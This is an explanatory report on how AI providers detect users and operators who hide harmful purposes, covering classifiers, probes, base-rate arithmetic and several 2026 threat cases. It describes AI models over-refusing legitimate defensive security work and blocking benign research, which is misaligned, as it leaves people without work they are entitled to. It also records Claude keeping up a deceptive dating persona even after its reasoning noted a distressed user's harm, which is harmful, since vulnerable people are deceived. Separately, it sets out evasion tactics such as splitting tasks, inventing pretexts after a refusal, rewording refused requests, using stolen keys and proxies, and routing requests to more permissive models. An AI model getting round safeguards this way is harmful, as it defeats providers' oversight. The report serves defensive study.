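# Detecting concealed malicious intent among operators and users of AI models

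## What a provider can see of the people who use its models

AI providers try to find and cut off customers who conceal harmful uses of their models. They work mostly from the traffic that reaches their own servers, which often looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used the company's Claude models to draft requests for quotes, write tender documents and look up suppliers. Any one of these requests could have come from an ordinary purchasing clerk. Anthropic concluded from the requests as a whole that the manager was seeking goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for Russian government and defence customers, and hiding where they would end up.

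A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An operator is a customer that builds a product or service on the provider's model and sets the model's instructions. A user is the person or program whose requests reach the model, directly or through an operator. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, defines these parties by their role in the conversation, so a developer who builds an app and then uses it is both operator and user. Threat reports also use "operator" to mean a person who runs an attack or a campaign.

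### The path of a request

A real example of the path comes from a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic tracks the studio as GTG-15001, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for an actor it has found misusing AI. Claude played about three quarters of the people on the apps, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. When a subscriber typed a message, the studio's server added the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model what part to play, and sent everything to the provider through the API, the interface programs use to reach a model. Claude wrote a reply, the server passed it on, and the subscriber read it as a message from a stranger.

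The provider can see the system prompt, the subscriber's messages and Claude's replies. It also has the details the account holder gave for sign-up and payment, the network address the requests come from, and the timing and rate of those requests. The address belongs to the studio's server, or to a proxy in front of it, because the subscriber's phone never contacts the provider. When someone uses the provider's own chat app, the account and address are the user's own, or at least the ones the user chose to present.

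In the dating case, Anthropic found that the system prompt read like that of an ordinary roleplay or companion service, and that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. Claude sent or received roughly 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic could see more from the accounts, the vast majority of which had ties to proxy networks of Chinese origin that it says it often disrupts through its broader detection of account abuse. In another case, a researcher working on avian influenza signed up through a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username and connected through rented servers in the United States. Another account exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days, for more than a dozen unrelated customers, through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Plenty of people have good reasons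 to use a private email address, so it proves nothing by itself, but the message volume and shared proxies are harder to explain innocently.

A provider may know almost nothing about the people who use an operator's product. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that operators send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, with each request. Operators should hash the username or email address (turn it into a scrambled string) so that OpenAI gets no identifying information, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* explains that operators can use a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* documents how Vercel's gateway, an intermediary between operators and providers, forwards the same kind of code to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including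 when a cloud platform such as Azure or Bedrock serves an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

A provider can use such a code to link one person's requests and block that person without blocking the whole operator. The provider does not learn the person's name, and it depends on the operator to make sure that each code corresponds to one person. OpenAI asks operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The code is of little use when the operator is the culprit, as the dating studio was, because the users it would single out are the victims.

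A provider cannot follow an answer after it leaves the provider's servers. Anthropic writes that its visibility into influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) "ends once it's live", and it fills the gap with open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. Its investigators found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly, but they could not determine what share of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude. A provider also cannot see work done with other companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models, and the dating studio used models from outside Anthropic for image editing and suggested replies.

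Providers sometimes learn from a conversation what happened outside it. A weapons-engineering cell in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Providers also see more when the model acts as an agent, running commands and reading the results, because they can then see the consequences of requests as well as the requests themselves. Anthropic could confirm that a Russia-based group was testing drone software on real hardware because the group loaded code onto its circuit boards during its sessions.

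### What the provider keeps and reads together

This material helps only if a person or program can put it together. Stateless monitoring judges each request alone, while stateful monitoring judges it together with earlier requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a procedure for GPT-5 and later models that uses both. A classifier, a model that scores text for membership of a prohibited category, sorts each request by risk without using earlier ones. OpenAI also counts how often an organisation's requests reach high risk levels. If they do so repeatedly, it returns an error and emails a warning, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access. Such counting would not have helped much with the Moscow manager, whose requests gave a classifier little to flag, so someone had to read them side by side.

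A provider can compare requests only if it has stored them. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's requests or the model's answers. Businesses with confidential material have reason to want it. A classifier can still score each request as it passes, but if suspicion arises a month later, investigators cannot go back and read the exchange.

Anthropic encountered this problem in May 2026 with a platform that served dozens of life-sciences researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of the researchers' requests. Its developers also used Claude outside that channel, through resellers and synthetic accounts, which gave Anthropic more to examine. After the resulting bans, the platform's end users kept reaching Claude through zero-data-retention partners.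 Anthropic now says it needs data retention, among other things, to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. The company has an interest in holding the data, but this case does support its claim.

### Four separate questions

People arguing about misuse easily confuse what a request says, what the answer enables, who is asking, and what they want it for, which is their intent. In the dating apps, a typical request amounted to a friendly message that needed a reply in character, and the answer enabled one more turn of small talk. The request came from a studio using rotating accounts, which wanted the reply in order to keep people paying for messages to someone who did not exist. A monitor could have correctly identified what the request said and what the answer enabled and still have had no grounds for concern.

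Each question requires different evidence. A classifier reads text, so it can help assess what a request says and, with more difficulty, what an answer would make possible. Account data and identity checks help establish who is asking. Investigators have to infer purpose, because the traffic doesn't record it directly. The inference is strongest when users explain themselves, as the Moscow manager did in briefings that openly described a way to get around European trade controls.

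Even when a provider understands a request and knows something about who sent it, the user's intent can remain unclear, because some knowledge and tools are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application about the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to disable the immune system. The text was clear and described a state-associated laboratory, but it did not settle the purpose of the work. Anthropic notes that such knowledge is equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving or enhancing its ability to disable the immune system. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists in any of its biological cases intended harm.

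Users who announce a harmful purpose are easy to detect, but they are probably not the ones who matter most. In biology, Anthropic treats overt malice as often a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. A monitor that relies on users stating harmful intent will therefore tend to catch the less capable actors.

### How an aim is hidden

A false pretext is a legitimate-sounding reason given for a request that has another purpose. Anthropic linked an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia to an Istanbul technology company. The platform was presented as a tool for defensive cyber intelligence and counter-disinformation. When Claude refused parts of the work, the actor negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. The reworded request may look acceptable to a monitor that sees it alone, because the evidence is its resemblance to the request Claude had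 just refused.

Some users lie about who they are. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so people working within or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, services that disguise where a connection comes from. Their account data hid their location, but in conversation they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles. A false identity can also serve as the pretext for a request. A China-based actor presented itself as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while using Claude to draft a Chinese-language proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic did not believe the story, but it could not establish which company or person was behind the account.

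Task splitting, which researchers call decomposition, divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The Yemeni cell spread its work on guidance software over multiple sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent, and it hid what products the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through.

When people reach a model through a reseller or proxy service, the provider sees the service's account instead of theirs. Someone using a stolen API key, the credential a program presents in place of a password, likewise appears under the owner's account. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, blending the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Users may not know that their requests pass through an intermediary. Anthropic found that Moonshot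 AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed that Kimi was answering them.

Users may also mislead a model without lying, because they may not know whom they work for or what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers assumed that their work was basic or defensive science. Such a researcher would have given a model a sincere but wrong explanation of an experiment's purpose.

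### Grounds for a ban

A provider can often close an account without determining what the user intended. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids certain uses, and its Supported Regions Policy separately forbids access from certain places. The Moscow manager broke both. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts in two cases of research on venoms and toxins for breaking the regional rule, although it described the work as largely therapeutic in its framing. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail to do so.

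Such rules let a provider act without establishing a user's purpose, which is much harder to do than establishing a disguised location or a failed check. But they can bar harmless users and miss malicious ones. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its report mentions no regional breach by the French advertising agency that it identified behind some 70 fake news sites.

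Bans can also reach accounts and companies that have done nothing objectionable themselves. Anthropic connected nine accounts with the Russian drone group, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. An operator can lose access because of its customers, since OpenAI may cut off a whole organisation after repeated violations. Ban totals therefore need careful reading. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of people behind them may be much smaller. A single actor in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news.

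### Threat reporting since 2024

Most public knowledge of these cases comes from the providers. Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint disclosures in February 2024. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations between January and October of that year. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered ten cases, including a likely job scam from Cambodia and covert influence attempts potentially linked to Russia and Iran. The October 2025 edition put the total at more than 40 networks. The February 2026 edition stressed that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform and not always to one model.

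Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The August report (Anthropic, 2025) covered several kinds of crime, including a romance-scam bot and services that sold synthetic identities. The November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), covered a single Chinese state-sponsored group that the company had detected in mid-September. Google published a threat tracker in 2026 on adversarial distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including conventional weapons, a new category. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) highlighted that category on 10 September.

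Some cases begin with information from outside the provider. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as origins of its leads. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found for its reports and that typical misuse looks different, so the reports are good evidence of what some actors do but not of how common it is.

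## Judging a single conversation

A provider does most of its screening during a conversation, using only the text of that conversation. The model may refuse requests that its developer trained it to turn down. The provider may also run separate classifiers on the request and the answer, along with probes, which are small classifiers that work from the model's internal calculations. Developers train these checks mainly to recognise kinds of content, so a user's purpose affects the result only to the extent that it shows in the text.

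### From request to answer

After training a model to predict text, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. The resulting model refuses as part of its ordinary behaviour and gives no separate score for how dangerous a request is. Refusal works best on openly harmful requests. An Iranian actor building tools to spy on people in Iran made some overtly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten of them, according to Anthropic. Refusal works less well when harmful work looks like ordinary work. Claude refused requests for explicit profiling and propaganda from two units linked to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, but it often helped them with surveillance software.

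A separate classifier adds a check that does not depend on how the model behaves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules for which content on these subjects the classifier should block, then uses them to generate artificial training conversations. Each conversation is labeled 1 if it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal and 0 if it does not. The classifier learns to predict this label, which contains no information about who is asking or why.

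Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers got past it by disguising the material so that the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the request, then scores the answer together with it as the model writes, and can stop the answer partway through. Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between those two results as a warning that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

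Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, which is why providers have turned to probes. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

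The labels used to train such a probe describe whole conversations, but the probe has to score them as they unfold. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless paragraph, and a naive method would train the probe to rate that paragraph as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead concentrate the training on the passages where the probe's score for harm is highest. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word does not trigger it.

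In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a slightly different arrangement, which Google uses against cyber misuse, on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. That system lets through prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% in one set-up, to a full language model with written instructions for judging them. Combining the probe and the language model produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

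Providers also have to decide which tasks to block, and they tend to do so by type of task. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5 let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same search in compiled programs because, according to Anthropic, attackers more commonly search compiled programs. As a result, a researcher with a good reason but only the compiled program gets no help, while an attacker who has the source code can get it. Anthropic's biology classifier likewise aims to keep known weapons from novices, so it allows much other work that could be used for good or harm.

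### Published error rates

A classifier can flag a harmless request or miss a harmful one. It flags a request when the score it assigns passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also causes more false alarms, so either error rate means little without the other.

Anthropic's classifiers now raise fewer false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original system raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The later system flagged 0.05% of queries in live Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of those flags were correct, so the false-alarm rate in that traffic was at most 0.05%, and the number of malicious users is unknown.

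To measure misses, Anthropic had people search for a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, that would work across eight weapons-related questions. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew out answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testing of the original design had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The new rate per attempt is much lower, but it is a rough estimate because it is based on one discovery. Expert testers outside the paid programme completely broke an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

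Kramár and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for cyber misuse. They tested their chosen probe on several kinds of harmless and harmful prompts and compared it with two Gemini models instructed to do the same job.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
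| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False alarm | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | Miss | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as part of a story | Miss | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |

The probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Security experts had chosen these questions, such as ones about past breaches and requests to check code for flaws, because they resemble attacks on the surface. The probe also missed three times as many attacks when the harmful aim emerged over several turns. Larger models did better on some measures and worse on others, so more computing power alone does not solve the problem. Kramár and colleagues add that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who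 adapt to the defence.

Developers publish their models' refusal rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. According to a review of one card on the forum LessWrong, *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of rule-breaking test requests but refused 0.23% of benign ones, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The mistaken refusals were mostly of requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Newer models do not always refuse more reliably, since *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6.

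Sometimes one kind of error falls as the other rises. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution" because the model has become better at hacking. These classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5*, a post in the Substack newsletter thezvi, relays Anthropic's claim that the Opus classifiers trigger 85% less often than before. Changes this large reflect both better classifiers and decisions about how much caution a given model needs.

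### What a flag is worth

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if malicious ones are rare enough. Suppose the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are malicious, is 1 in 100,000, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These are round numbers for illustration, since the true base rate is not public.

Out of 10 million requests, 100 are malicious, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000. Only 95 of roughly 10,095 flagged requests are malicious, about 0.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

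P(malicious | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0094

The flag is strong evidence that makes malice more than 900 times as likely as before, but the starting probability was so low that the request is still almost certainly harmless. Catching every malicious request instead of 95% would raise the share of flagged requests that are malicious only to just under 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 8.7%. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

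If 1 in 100,000 requests were malicious, Anthropic's published flag rate of 0.05% would mean 50 flags for every malicious request, so at most 2% of flags could point to a malicious user. Many of the other flags might still correctly identify requests for forbidden content, because a curious student can make those requests too.

Blocking on such weak odds can be reasonable. In the worked example, the provider blocks about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one, but 999 of every 1,000 harmless requests still go through. A wrongly blocked user loses one answer, while the answer to a malicious request might contribute to a mass-casualty attack. However, some users would be wrongly blocked more often than others. At the probe's error rate on harmless security questions, an analyst who asked 50 of them in a day could expect three or four blocks.

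Human review of every flagged conversation quickly becomes impractical. Reviewers would have to read more than 10,000 conversations to find 95 malicious requests, which would take around 840 hours at five minutes per conversation. A second classifier can reduce the number they have to read. If it kept 95% of the malicious requests and only 1% of the harmless ones, about 190 conversations would remain, nearly half of them malicious.

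That calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but both will often misclassify a harmless question that looks like an attack. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, which helps explain why the combination worked well. Reviewers can correct a classifier's mistake about a harmless conversation, but if the content really is dual-use, they may not be able to tell from the text what the user wants it for.

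A single flag is a poor basis for a ban. If each flagged request in the example came from a different account, banning after one flag would close about 10,000 innocent accounts along with 95 malicious ones. The provider needs more evidence before banning an account, such as repeated flags. A flag is also stronger evidence when there is already reason for suspicion. In a group of requests where 1 in 1,000 is malicious, about 49% of this classifier's flags would be correct.

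### Claims about purpose

Users often explain a request by saying, for example, that they are testing a system with its owner's permission or that the task is for a course. Attackers make the same claims because they are easy to fake. Such a claim should reassure a provider only to the extent that honest users make it more often than malicious ones. If a flagged request has odds of 1 to 105 of being malicious, and honest users make the claim three times as often, the odds fall to 1 to 315. If both groups make it equally often, the odds don't change. Once a claim reliably gets answers, attackers have a reason to make it more often.

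Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker linked to China who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system that had already been broken into. Gemini declined. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The hacker kept using this pretext when asking for help with phishing, exploitation and tools for controlling hacked servers. Google says elsewhere that this went on for several weeks.

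Google notes that the same prompts would have been benign from someone actually taking part in a competition. A better prompt classifier can't separate the two cases, because identical prompts must receive the same score. The user's explanation was a little suspicious because it came only after a refusal, but honest users also explain themselves when a model refuses. The later requests about phishing were stronger evidence, because phishing is hard to reconcile with a competition, but a provider could notice this only by comparing requests over time.

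TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, tried similar stories on Gemini, claiming to need help with a final university project or a paper on cybersecurity. It also asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. These details exposed the group, though its stated purpose had revealed little, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used them to disrupt the wider campaign. Such pretexts are common among capable attackers. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, posed as a security firm.

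Models can also treat an honest explanation as a warning sign. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where authorised student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models released in 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) refused, deflected or gave answers too vague to use for 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a system, and 34.3% for malware analysis.

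The models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who said they were authorised or in a competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. People may be more likely to explain themselves when a task sounds dangerous, which could account for some of the difference. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from the refused prompts and tried again, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The claims therefore seem to have caused most of the difference. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, or that the claims drew attention to how sensitive the task was.

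The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms common in attacks and 11.2% of those that didn't. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both such terms and a claim of authorisation. But a simple list of suspicious words and claims predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a measure based on the overall meaning of each prompt did much better. The models appear to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, which is a problem for defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them.

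Going by the study's overall rates, only about 5 or 6% of the prompts contained a claim of authorisation, so the figures for that group rest on perhaps 140 prompts. The models are also old. Because every user was honest, the study cannot show whether, or how often, a false claim would have helped an attacker. The evidence on dishonest users consists mostly of individual cases such as Google's.

Newer models may instead err by trusting users too readily. Anthropic found in testing that Claude Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. The LessWrong reviewer considered Opus 4.5's mistaken refusals tolerable partly because users can usually persuade Claude to change its mind, but an attacker can give the same explanation as an honest user. Rejecting such claims turns away defenders as well as impostors, and accepting them helps both,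 so any real improvement has to come from evidence outside the conversation, such as a check on who the customer is.

### When the operator is lying

An operator also states a purpose in its system prompt, but this may reveal little about its intent. The system prompt of the dating-app studio GTG-15001 resembled that of an ordinary companion service. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 distinct AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

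The system prompt told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to avoid requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. These instructions look damning once the fraud is known, but a legitimate role-play service, whose customers know they are talking to software, may also want its characters to stay in character. The prompt left out the fact that the studio's customers had been told they were talking to real people.

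The studio hired real people to handle video calls and social media follows, which Claude could not do, and this made the deception harder for customers to detect. Subscribers used up a limited allowance by matching and exchanging messages, and paid for more. The studio's software tracked which subscribers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. All of this happened outside the conversations Claude received.

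Little in any of the messages would have led a content classifier to flag them. Reading more of a conversation would not have helped much either, even though Claude sent or received an average of about 94 messages per person. Claude replied in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which the subscriber had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued in the role.

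## Research that serves both harmful and legitimate ends

The dating studio concealed its intent from Anthropic by leaving one fact out of its system prompt. In parts of biology, a monitor can have all the technical content of a request and still be unable to determine what the work is for. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why beneficial and harmful work are hard to tell apart. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the virus it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that sharply lower blood pressure.

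### Why understanding the request is not enough

The argument has four premises:

1. People doing legitimate research and people working on a weapon sometimes send the same request.
2. The answer that would help one of them most would also help the other most.
3. A classifier that sees only the conversation has to treat identical conversations alike.
4. Nothing else the provider knows about the customer reliably tells the two apart.

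If all four are true, the provider can only help both people or turn both away.

Harmful and legitimate research overlap. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of tools that show how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. These tools guide vaccine development, but they could also help someone design a more harmful variant. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment from 2026 that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, so some requests may come from one of these programmes. But there are few innocent reasons to ask how to load a biological product into a device for spreading it, and a classifier can block that request without knowing anything about the sender.

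The same answer is more likely to serve both legitimate and harmful ends when the question is professional rather than casual, because professionals need more detail. A student who wants to know why some strains of influenza are worse than others needs only a general explanation, which would be of little use to a weapons programme. A virologist planning an experiment needs specifics that a weapons programme would also want.

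The premise about classifiers is true by definition, as in the capture-the-flag case. However well the classifier reads, the chance that a sender is malicious remains the share of malicious people among everyone who sends that request. Blocking such a request prevents more harm than it causes only if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is that share, H is the extra harm the answer would let a malicious sender do, and B is the good it would let an honest sender do. If 1 sender in 10,000 were malicious, H would have to be more than 9,999 times B. That may well be so for a virus that could start a pandemic, and it is much less likely for a study of painkillers. Nobody can fill in these numbers with confidence, but the formula does show what a provider can change. It can reduce H by giving less detail, or it can learn something about the customer that raises or lowers p.

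### Five cases from 2026

The best public evidence on what a provider can learn about such customers comes from the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to create or enhance a biological property, in this case the virus's ability to spread and to escape the immune system. The application suggested that civilian researchers were pursuing the work, but a military research institute was to carry it out. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked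 every related exchange. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the research was meant for a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

The investigation led to the platform described earlier, which hid researchers' requests behind a zero-data-retention service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts but does not cite a specific rule for the bans, although the platform had been evading Anthropic's regional blocks. The operator regained access within days. Claude then helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. The platform's developer also had Claude write much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models, and described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.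 Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report*, a newsletter post on the cases, that the company has not said which other model received the requests or whether it answered them.

A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. Anthropic worried about the research plan, signs that the group probably had physical access to the virus, and the effort to hide the researcher's location and identity. But the research also had a credible institutional setting and could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic describes the help as primarily clerical, but the tasks it lists include designing the study and deciding which experiments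 to prioritise, which sounds like more than clerical work. The company banned the account, again without naming a particular rule, though the researcher was in an unsupported region.

Claude gave much more capable help with the orthopoxvirus grant application mentioned earlier. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The proposal involved live viruses at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. The classifier did not block it because the application explicitly focused on weakening the virus. The most suspicious signs came from the account, which was the busy one described earlier that shared proxies with a banned account farm. Anthropic also banned this account but does not give a separate reason.

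The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules from several groups of animals, then a system for generating improved versions. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. Anthropic noted that the work belonged to a state-supported programme and that international compliance assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins in that location. The researcher had cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design, but a careful scientist might do the same.

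In the remaining case, a researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins on a computer, largely for therapeutic purposes, as part of a national research programme. Claude also helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. In both toxin cases, the biology classifier let most of the work through. It was working as designed, since it is meant to catch novices seeking known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts under its regional rule, which a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken.

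### What institution, funding and secrecy reveal

Harmless scientists commonly work at military institutes, receive state grants or disguise their location, though all three sound incriminating. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in the report are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious on its own. He also said that a military affiliation doesn't make a research programme offensive, since the United States military also funds work on diseases that threaten its troops.

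Anthropic's 30-day review of activity tied to adversarial state institutions supports him, since most of the roughly 35 research efforts were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Gounder notes that the company did not say how many. If most of the work linked to these institutions is ordinary, the link alone can't show that a project is harmful. It may still raise p, because a state weapons programme is more likely to work through a state institution than through a randomly chosen laboratory.

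Funding is even less useful to a monitor. Governments pay for a great deal of medical research, so one would expect a toxin project to have a national programme behind it whether or not the project is harmless.

Secrecy is harder to dismiss as evidence of harmful intent. Koblentz told Gounder that wanting to keep work secret can indicate a weapons program, but that scientists may also disguise their connections and use false accounts just to reach the best tools available. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity likewise said that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around a regional block. Anyone in a blocked country must hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it does little to distinguish harmful researchers there from harmless ones. The instruction to keep the toxin reports vague is stronger evidence because a regional block doesn't explain it, though scientists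 sometimes conceal unpublished work from competitors.

A monitor would greatly overstate the evidence of malicious intent if it treated state funding, official connections and a disguised location as three independent signs. A harmless virologist at a state institute in a blocked country is likely to have all three, because they all follow from where the virologist works.

Koblentz would judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active programme. Much of this information is not in the provider's records, and a person has to gather and weigh it. Context can therefore justify an investigation, as in the chikungunya case, even if it doesn't establish what the research is for. The premise that nothing else distinguishes the two groups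 is too strong for a thorough investigation but about right for an automated check.

### Researchers who do not know the purpose

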